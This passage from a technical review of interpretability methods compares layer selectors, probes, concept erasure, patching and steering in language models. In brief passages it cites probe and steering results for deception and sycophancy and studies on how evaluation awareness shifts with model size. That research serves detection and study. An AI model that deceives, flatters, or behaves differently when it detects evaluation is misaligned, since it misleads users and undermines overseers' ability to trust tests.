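so $k$ equally strong directions give $e = k$. $R_\ell$ is high when the singular values do not follow a simple power law. $S_\ell$ is high when the weakest directions are not too weak relative to the strongest and the intrinsic dimension is large. $P_\ell$ is a mild preference for late-middle layers, proportional to $d^4(1-d)$ at relative depth $d$, with its maximum at 0.8. The researchers rescaled each ingredient across the layers of a model before adding the terms.

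On 383 combinations of encoder, dataset, pooling and probe, the selectors performed as follows:

| Selector | Gain over the last layer (points) | Found the best layer | Found one of the best three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Geometry Index | 1.20 | 28.5% | 51.7% |
| Effective rank alone | 0.45 | 23.8% | 42.8% |
| Always the last layer | 0 | 23.5% | 38.9% |
| Intrinsic dimension alone | −0.90 | 15.4% | 34.7% |
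| Best layer in hindsight | 3.00 | 100% | 100% |

The index recovers 40% of the possible gain without any labels, which makes it useful when none are available. It is a weak way to locate a concept, though, because it misses the best layer in more than 70% of cases. Some of these misses are not real failures, because the "best layer in hindsight" is the one with the highest test score and so has the same selection bias as any other peak. Where a curve is flat, even a perfect selector would often miss it. However, the researchers compared versions of the index on the same 383 combinations, which may make the final version look slightly better than it is.

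For left-to-right models, the gain was only 0.11 points. This figure comes from four small models tested only on multiple-choice questions, so it neither supports nor rules out geometric selection in larger language models.

Labels did not always help either. On the 191 combinations that used the summary token, a weighted average of all layers, with weights trained on labelled texts, scored 0.683, below both the index (0.697) and the last layer (0.692). The best layer in hindsight scored 0.715.

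Any measure computed without labels, such as intrinsic dimension, describes the layer as a whole. If a researcher labels the same sentences once for tense and once for sentiment, the measure gives the same layer both times, even if probes for the two concepts peak at opposite ends of the model. Researchers can use such a measure to choose where to start when labels are scarce, but they need labeled data to make the final choice.

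### What a disagreement between methods indicates

The methods answer different questions, so they can all be correct and still name different layers. Each also has a characteristic error:

| Method | What it measures | What it needs | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | How well a linear rule predicts the label | Labelled texts and a held-out set | Success through word identity or other surface features |
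| MLP probe | How well a nonlinear rule predicts the label | More labelled texts | The probe learns part of the task itself |
| Selectivity | The advantage over memorising words | A control task with one random label per word type | A peak that is too late, because word identity fades |
| Separation score | The distance between class averages relative to the total spread | Labelled texts but no training | A dip when unrelated variation grows |
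| Fisher's criterion | Separation along the best direction | Many texts, or shrinkage | Instability with fewer texts than dimensions |
| Logit lens | How strongly the output matrix favours a word | A one-token answer | An onset that is too late, or none |
| Tuned lens | The same after a learned linear correction | General text for training | An early guess at the output looks like the concept |
| Label-free geometry | The overall arrangement of the activations | Unlabelled texts | One layer for all concepts |
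| Intervention | The effect of a change on the output | Access to the model while it runs | Confusion of the concept's role with the effect of depth |

A disagreement between two methods is often more informative than either result alone, provided that both used the same texts, token position and layer numbering:

| Disagreement | Likely explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The linear probe succeeds many layers before the logit lens | The concept is accessible but not yet aligned with the output matrix | Fit a linear map from the layer to the same answer words |
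| The MLP probe does much better than the linear probe | The layout is nonlinear, as with XOR, or the MLP has learned the task | Run the control task and vary the number of training texts |
| Accuracy peaks before selectivity | Word identity becomes harder to read with depth | Plot real and control accuracy separately |
| Accuracy stays level while the separation score dips | Variation unrelated to the concept has grown | Measure the spread along the concept direction only |
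| A probe peaks far from the peak in intrinsic dimension | The model's general processing changes at a depth unrelated to the concept | Rely on the measure that uses labels |
| Averaged tokens give an early peak and the last token a late one | The words reveal the label before attention moves the information | Plot a separate curve for each position |
| Intervention works best well before the probe's peak | Later blocks have already used the concept, or depth affects the intervention | Compare with control interventions at the same depth |

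The gap between the trained MLP and the logit lens on arithmetic prompts in Gemma-2-2B fits either of the first two rows.

Bajwa and Poesio's results are an example of the last row. They looked for the five neighbouring layers at which adding a direction most changed the model's judgement of a text:

| Behaviour | Best layer for detection | Best layers for steering |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 11–15 |
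| High stakes | 20 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 6–10 |

For two of the three behaviours, the layer where the probe detects best is nine or ten layers after the last of the layers where steering works best. A researcher who had steered only at the probe's best layer might have concluded that the model makes little use of the concept.

### Comparing models of different sizes

Models differ in their number of layers, so comparisons between them usually use relative depth. The comparison is meaningful if the texts, token position, type of probe and rule for choosing the layer are the same. Bajwa and Poesio's comparison with an earlier study does not meet this condition, because they chose their layer by the AUROC of a difference of means, while the earlier study used the accuracy of a logistic probe. Their detection layer for high stakes is 20 of 32, a relative depth of 0.63, and the earlier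 study's is 31 of 80, or 0.39, in a model with 70 billion parameters. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that the larger model may develop an understanding of the stakes earlier, but on a flat curve, the change of probe and metric alone could move the peak considerably.

Relative depth can also create a trend across models when the number of blocks needed is constant. If a concept always becomes accessible after eight blocks, its relative depth is 0.25 in a model with 32 blocks and 0.10 in one with 80. It is therefore worth reporting the number of blocks as well.

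In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) reports that evaluation awareness in the Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families was easiest to detect in the late layers of smaller models and the early layers of larger ones. The study covered 11 models, including some from Llama 3.2.

Noël re-examined this result using Manek's released data. Resampling the texts moved the peak across 26% of the layers in the median case (about seven layers in a 28-layer model) and up to 83% in the worst. Noël concludes that the peak layer cannot show whether depth shifts with size, but says that depth may well shift. Random errors like these would normally blur a real trend, but with only a few models in each family, an apparent trend could also arise by chance, so the claim remains open.

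Noël also discusses a conflict between Manek's study and a 2025 study by Chaudhary and colleagues over the strength of the signal, not its depth. Chaudhary and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the score and model size across 15 models, while Manek found a negative one. Both results lie within the range that Noël produced by changing the prompts. Picking the best of many layers doesn't explain the rise, because the correlation was still 0.56 after Noël subtracted the score that this choice alone would produce.

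For their main comparison, Acharya and colleagues compared whole bands of layers rather than peak layers. They probed 12 evenly spaced layers in each of 16 models, which limits the resolution to about 0.08 of the depth. When the prompt asked for the last letter of a word, probe accuracy at the end of the question rose early, at a relative depth of about 0.1, by a similar amount in every model. It rose again in the second half of the network, and much further in larger models. The advantage of prompts that asked the question over prompts that only mentioned the word grew with model size in the late band, but not detectably in the first quarter of the layers.

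Comparing peaks could have badly misrepresented these curves. If a small model reaches 0.75 in the early band and 0.74 in the late band, and a larger model reaches 0.75 and 0.80, the peak moves from a relative depth of about 0.1 to the second half of the network. Yet the early layers are equally good in both models, and the late layers differ by only six points.

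## Testing by intervention whether the model uses the concept at that layer

Once a researcher has chosen a layer, the remaining step is to change the activations there and see whether the model's output changes.

### A concept the model has no use for

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) gave an early demonstration that probes can detect a concept a network did not need for its task. The networks decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Some were trained only on sentence pairs in the past tense, so tense could not help with the decision, and others on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses. Probes for tense did almost equally well on both kinds. On the simplest network, which adds up word vectors, probe accuracy was 82.2% after past-tense training and 82.4% after mixed training, where guessing would have given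 50%. The largest gap in any network was 78.4% against 80.4%.

Much of this information came from pretrained word vectors. When the networks started from random word vectors, probe accuracy fell to 60–63% but was again about the same whether or not tense was useful. In an artificial task, a network had to compare the first letters of two strings, and the researchers inserted the letter "c" at random into half the strings. Probes still detected the "c" well above chance, though less well in smaller networks.

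These networks were not transformers, and the probe was an MLP. Language models are also a harder case, because almost any property of a text helps predict some later word. Researchers need to know whether the model uses the property at the layer and position where the probe finds it.

### Removing one direction

The simplest test deletes the probe's direction from the activation. If $\hat w$ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, then

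$$h' = h - (\hat w^\top h)\,\hat w$$

Because $\hat w^\top h' = 0$ for every text, the original probe's output is always the same. The researcher then continues the forward pass from $h'$ and measures how much the model's output changes.

Setting the projection to zero can be a large change in itself. If the projection averages 50 in one class and 52 in the other, zero is far outside its normal range. Replacing the projection with the overall average, 51, removes the difference between the classes and moves each activation by only about 1. Sun and colleagues saw the same contrast between setting values to zero and setting them to their average when they studied massive activations.

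A drop in performance after removing the probe direction is evidence that the model uses the concept only if it exceeds the drop from removing a random direction. This test is easy to pass because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, activations vary very little along most random directions. Jiang therefore also removed random directions whose variance was within 20% of the probe direction's. In all 32 cases, the models lost at most 0.4% of their above-chance accuracy when these directions were removed.

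The probe's direction can also have too little variance. Converting a probe from standardised to raw units divides each weight by that dimension's standard deviation, which gives more weight to dimensions that hardly vary. In a pretrained Mamba model, Jiang found a probe direction with no more variance than a random one. Removing it had almost no effect, which doesn't show whether the model uses the concept.

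### When a second copy remains

Suppose that every text in one class has the activation (1, 1), every text in the other has (−1, −1), and the probe uses only the first coordinate. Removing that coordinate leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). The old probe now fails, but a new one can use the second coordinate and separate the classes perfectly. What happens to the model's output depends on which coordinate the later blocks read:

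| Direction removed | Old probe | Refitted probe | Model that reads the first coordinate | Model that reads the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| First coordinate | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Second coordinate | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| The diagonal (1, 1) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the second row, the old probe's score collapses in both models, but the output changes in only one. A fall in the probe's score therefore shows that the intervention affected the direction the probe was using, but it is not evidence about the model.

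How much of the class difference survives depends on the angle $\theta$ between the probe's direction and the difference of means $\delta$:

$$\|\delta'\| = \|\delta\|\,\sin\theta$$

At 45 degrees, as in the example, 71% of the distance between the class averages remains. At 60 degrees, 87% remains.

In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang tested how often this happens in trained networks of five architectures: a transformer, two versions of Mamba and two older recurrent networks. Each network had four layers with 128-dimensional activations and learned one of three tasks, with four training runs for each pair of architecture and task. In the parity task, the network outputs whether it has read an odd or even number of ones. In the reordering task, it tracks three objects through a series of rearrangements, and in the bracket task it outputs the nesting depth.

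After removing one direction at the layer where the target first became readable, Jiang trained a new probe. In 58 of the 60 runs, its accuracy was within 0.02 of the original. On brackets, the transformer's probe scored 1.000 before and after, although the model itself lost close to a third of its accuracy. On Parity and reordering, the models lost between 0 and 4.9%. (The paper is not consistent here: an appendix gives Parity losses of 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer.)

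Jiang correctly concludes that neither a large drop nor a drop near zero can show whether the model needs the concept, because the information was still there in both cases. However, a large drop that variance-matched random directions do not reproduce is still evidence that the model uses the probe's direction. A small drop is weaker evidence, and training one more probe is enough to show when a small drop is uninformative.

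### Removing everything a linear probe can read

*Null It Out* had already reported that projecting out a single classifier is often not enough. *Null It Out* (2020) therefore repeats the projection, a method known as iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear probe for the concept.
2. Project its directions out of all the activations.
3. Train a new probe on what is left.
4. Continue until no probe beats always guessing the most common label.

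The product of the projections, $P = P_m \cdots P_2 P_1$, removes everything that the probes found. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied $P$ to BERT's last layer to test whether BERT uses that information, and measured how well it could still predict each word. Before they applied $P$, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly because each word was visible in the input.

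| Property | Directions removed, of 768 | Probe accuracy before | Word accuracy after | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependencies | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Parts of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Parts of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
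| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries are easy to read at the last layer, but removing them doesn't make BERT worse at predicting words. For the 12 parts of speech, the gap between 61.9% and 89.7% is good evidence that BERT uses them. The result for dependencies is almost uninformative, because removing any 738 of the layer's 768 directions would destroy it. Elazar and colleagues also found no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal, but they tested only six properties, which is too few to establish that there is none.

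The kinds of errors a model makes after an intervention can be more informative than the drop in accuracy. When the researchers masked the words BERT had to predict and removed part-of-speech information from its representations, accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. Removing random directions instead left accuracy on determiners at 84%. Without part-of-speech information, BERT often predicted nouns and verbs where small grammatical words belonged, as one would expect if the intervention had removed part of speech in particular.

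Removing a concept may still remove related properties. As a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the true labels back to the model as extra inputs and retrained its output layer. With the words visible, this fully restored accuracy after the 12 parts of speech were removed, but restored it only to 73.8% after dependencies were removed, so removing dependencies had also destroyed other information. This control is lenient because adding labels and retraining raised accuracy by 3–4 points even when nothing had been removed.

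Jiang used the same iterative method on the small networks and on two pretrained models, which Jiang had fine-tuned for the tasks. The last two columns give the share of above-chance accuracy that the model lost:

| Task and model | Directions removed | Refitted probe (chance) | Loss, probe directions | Loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, transformer | 96 of 128 | 65.6% (50%) | 94.5% | 0.1% |
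| Parity, Mamba | 72 of 128 | 51.2% (50%) | 46.4% | 0.0% |
| Reordering, transformer | 96 of 128 | 19.4% (17%) | 96.8% | 3.9% |
| Brackets, transformer | 100 of 128 | 31.4% (9%) | 93.2% | 58.6% |
| Brackets, transformer, fewer directions | 32 of 128 | not given | 82.9% | 3.8% |
| Parity, Pythia-160M | 140 of 768 | 53.8% (50%) | 71.3% | 2.4% |
| Parity, Mamba-130M | 255 of 768 | 63.5% (50%) | 88.6% | 1.3% |

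For Parity, removing one direction had suggested that the models hardly use what the probe reads, but removing the larger subspace suggests that they do use it. The number of directions removed also matters. In the bracket rows, removing 32 random directions reduces accuracy only slightly, while removing 100 reduces it by more than half.

Many of these erasures were incomplete, because Jiang stopped at 100 directions in the small networks and 256 in the pretrained ones. Only 4 of the 16 runs on pretrained networks reached chance. The random subspaces matched the probe subspaces in dimension but not in variance, so part of the difference in effect could come from how much variance each removed. Results also varied widely between runs. In one Parity run with the small Mamba, removing 23 directions left a new probe at 51.4% accuracy, yet the model's performance did not drop. This is hard to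 explain because the directions were removed at the last of four layers, where little more than the output layer remains to read the answer.

### Erasure in one step

Removing hundreds of directions is often unnecessary. *LEACE* (2023) proves that, under a convex loss such as that of logistic regression, linear probes can do no better than a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same average activation. Equal averages are sufficient because convexity ensures that a linear probe's average loss on a class is never lower than its loss at the class average. When the averages are equal, the probe therefore can do no better than a rule that gives every text the same output.

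An eraser therefore only has to make the averages equal, and LEACE does this with the smallest possible change to the activations. For two classes, its formula reduces to

$$h' = h - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of all the activations. The fraction measures the concept along the direction of linear discriminant analysis, and the formula subtracts the result along the difference of means.

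In the earlier example of truth and formality, truth moves the first coordinate and formality moves both. Projecting out the difference of means turns $(h_1, h_2)$ into $(0, h_2)$. LEACE instead gives $(h_2/2,\ h_2)$, which keeps the part of the first coordinate that can be predicted from the second. The average squared change is 2.5 with LEACE and 3 with the projection.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that, for a two-class concept, LEACE removes at most one direction once the activations have equal variance in all directions. Projecting out the difference between the class means also makes the two classes' averages equal in one step. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that, for removing gender from word vectors, this single projection blocked linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed other relations between words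 less.

This limits what we can conclude from Jiang's refitted probes. The probes regained accuracy because the directions of trained probes differ from the difference of means. In the example with two copies, the difference of means is the diagonal, and removing it leaves both classes at (0, 0). To remove one direction for a two-class concept, a researcher should therefore remove the difference of means or use LEACE, and still refit the probe on held-out texts. As a control, the researcher can use the same formula to remove a direction computed from shuffled labels.

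A linear rule can still beat chance when the two classes have equal averages. Suppose a coordinate is 1, 1 and −2 for three texts in one class and −1, −1 and 2 for three texts in the other. Both averages are zero, so logistic regression gives the coordinate zero weight, but the rule "positive means the first class" gets four of the six texts right. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also warns that equal averages do not guarantee an AUROC of 0.5, and in this example it is 0.44.

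A nonlinear function can recover much more than a linear one. In the earlier XOR example, true and false sentences have the same average before the model computes the product of the two features, so LEACE would change nothing at that layer. The next block would still make truth linearly readable.

### Replacing an activation

Activation patching can test whether a layer's activation is enough to determine the output. The researcher copies it from a run on one input into a run on a second input with a different answer. If $\ell$ is the logit of the first input's answer, the recovery is

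$$r = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{second}}}{\ell_{\text{first}} - \ell_{\text{second}}}$$

A value of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the patch fully restored the first answer.

Jiang patched the second-to-last block of Mamba-130M at the position where the model gives its answer. Recovery was 97.5% for Parity and 98.4% for brackets, even though all other positions kept their activations from the second input. In the same model, removing the probe's direction at a late layer had almost no effect on Parity, so a state can nearly determine the answer even when no single direction in it seems to matter. At the last block, recovery must be 100% because only the output layer follows. High recovery near the end of a model is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the concept there.

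Patching a whole vector from one text into another also transfers everything else that differs between them, so the two texts should differ only in the concept, as contrast pairs do. A useful control is to copy the activation from a third text that has the same concept label as the recipient but differs in other ways. If that patch changes the answer just as much, the effect does not come from the concept.

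A narrower patch replaces only the component along the concept's direction:

$$h' = h + \hat w\hat w^\top (h_{\text{source}} - h)$$

Even patching can mislead. Jiang recounts work by Makelov and colleagues (2024) in which a patch changed the output as if the feature had changed, but acted through a parallel pathway that is normally dormant. Researchers can check for this by also removing the patched component. If the model normally uses that component, removing it should also impair the model's performance.

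### Adding a direction

Steering adds a vector $v$ to the activation with some strength $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The output should move towards the concept for positive $\alpha$ and away from it for negative $\alpha$, while answers unrelated to the concept stay the same. Random vectors of equal length are the basic control. When comparing layers, the vector's length also has to grow with the size of the activations.

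A steering effect shows that later blocks respond to the direction, but not that they depend on it in ordinary text. The effect also varies with the direction chosen. Marks and Tegmark's probes had similar accuracy, but their directions had quite different effects when added to the model's activations. In the example with two copies, adding (−2, 0) to (1, 1) reverses the output of a probe that reads the first coordinate but doesn't change the output of a model that reads the second. Adding (−2, −2) reverses both. Both additions change the probe's score by the same amount, so only the model's output can distinguish them.

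Gradients provide a preliminary check that takes less computation, because they predict the effects of very small changes without running each one. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, measured how much of the gradient of Pythia's next-token loss lies in a probe's subspace. They compared this share with the one expected for a random subspace of equal dimension, then subtracted the same measure for a control task with random labels. A positive result means the loss is especially sensitive to the probe's directions, but it does not show what would happen if those directions were fully removed.

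### Why the best layer for intervention can differ

In the 30-block model from the start, block 9 computes the truth of a statement at its last word, block 12 copies it to the full stop, and block 22 uses it to choose an answer. If there are no other copies, complete removal at a single point has these effects:

| Where and when | Can a probe read truth there? | Does removal change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
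| Last word, after block 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Last word, after block 15 | Yes | No, block 12 has already copied it |
| Full stop, after block 10 | No | No, block 12 copies it later |
| Full stop, after block 17 | Yes | Yes |
| Full stop, after block 25 | Yes | No, block 22 has already used it |

A probe can read truth in four of these cases, but removing it changes the model's output in only two. Plotting probe accuracy and the effect of removal across layers and positions would show where the model moves the concept and where it uses it.

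Later blocks can also recompute the concept from information that the intervention left in place. Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from individual layers of BERT and probed the layers that followed. With the words visible, probe accuracy was only 6–13 points below normal after removal from one of the first seven layers, but 17–46 points below after removal in the second half of the network. When the researchers hid the words, the pattern reversed, and removal at layer 2 left later probes only 33–42% accurate. One likely reason is that BERT can work out the part of speech again while the word's identity is available, but has much less information to use when the word is hidden.

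The effects on BERT's word predictions did not follow the probe curves either. When the words to be predicted were masked, removing part-of-speech information hurt predictions most around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes read it well only in the last layers. When the words were left visible, the largest loss was 41 points at layer 11, while probe accuracy exceeded 80% at every layer. Tenney and colleagues had placed part of speech early in BERT, but they used a larger version of the model and measured where the information becomes readable.

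*LEACE* proposes concept scrubbing, which applies the eraser to every layer in turn to stop later blocks from recomputing the concept. This is a stronger test of whether the model needs the concept at all, but it doesn't show which layer matters.

An early change also passes through more blocks, which can amplify a small steering vector, spread it to other positions or cancel it. Henry's comparison of ablations therefore needed controls at a similar depth. Henry also measured the outcome geometrically, not by changes in what the model writes.

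Jiang compared the two kinds of peak directly on the bracket task, removing the probe's direction at every layer of three pretrained models (layers count from 0):

| Model | Probe peak | Loss when removed there | Layer of largest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, 12 blocks | Layer 11 | 18.6% | Layer 7 | 30.2% ± 19.0 |
| Pythia-410M, 24 blocks | Layer 22 | 3.8% | Layer 9 | 21.2% ± 23.0 |
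| Mamba-130M, 24 blocks | Layer 23 | 0.7% | Layer 19 | 46.3% ± 19.9 |

Jiang's claim that the two peaks differ in every pretrained model is true only for brackets. On Parity and reordering, both peaks in Pythia-160M are at layer 11, and the losses there are small. The probe's peak is also hard to locate precisely, because its accuracy in Pythia-160M was at or near its ceiling from layer 6 onward.

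The last row shows that removing a single direction can be misleading. After block 23, only a normalisation and the output layer remain, and they have to get the bracket depth from that block's activation. The model must therefore use the information there, but removing the probe's direction reduces performance by only 0.7% because other directions carry the same information.

### Finding a fact and editing it

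The same mismatch appears with individual facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied causal tracing, a form of activation patching. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original MLP activations in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the probability returns:

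$$\text{tracing effect} = p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise, restored layers}) - p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise})$$

Hase and colleagues found that the size of the tracing effect at a layer barely predicts how well a fact can be edited there, even though a large effect seems to show that the layer carries the fact. They tested 652 facts with ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing one MLP's weights. At layer 6, the usual choice, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to change (correlation −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was near zero. Over all the layers they tested, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

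These figures partly reflect a ceiling effect, because ROME achieved over 96% of the possible change at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the result held in other experiments where edit success varied more. Across several editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The largest addition came from edits that forced the model to give the right answer despite the noise, which was the goal most similar to tracing.

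Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute, because all layers add to the same residual stream. Many layers would then be able to store a fact, even if only some actually do. They do not find this explanation fully satisfactory, since later blocks should depend on where information enters the stream.

In a later paper, Jiang cites this work as a precedent for the gap between the layer where probe accuracy peaks and the layer where ablation has the most effect. Billa's results partly differ, since logit lens accuracy did predict which layers respond to steering. The two findings are compatible because the logit lens measures alignment with the output matrix, while causal tracing measures which activations can restore an answer.

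To test whether a probe selected the right layer, researchers need to run the same intervention at every layer, with a random control at each, and measure the model's output each time. They often intervene only at the selected layer and take success as support for the location. If the intervention would have worked equally well ten layers earlier, its success supports the direction the probe found but not the choice of layer.
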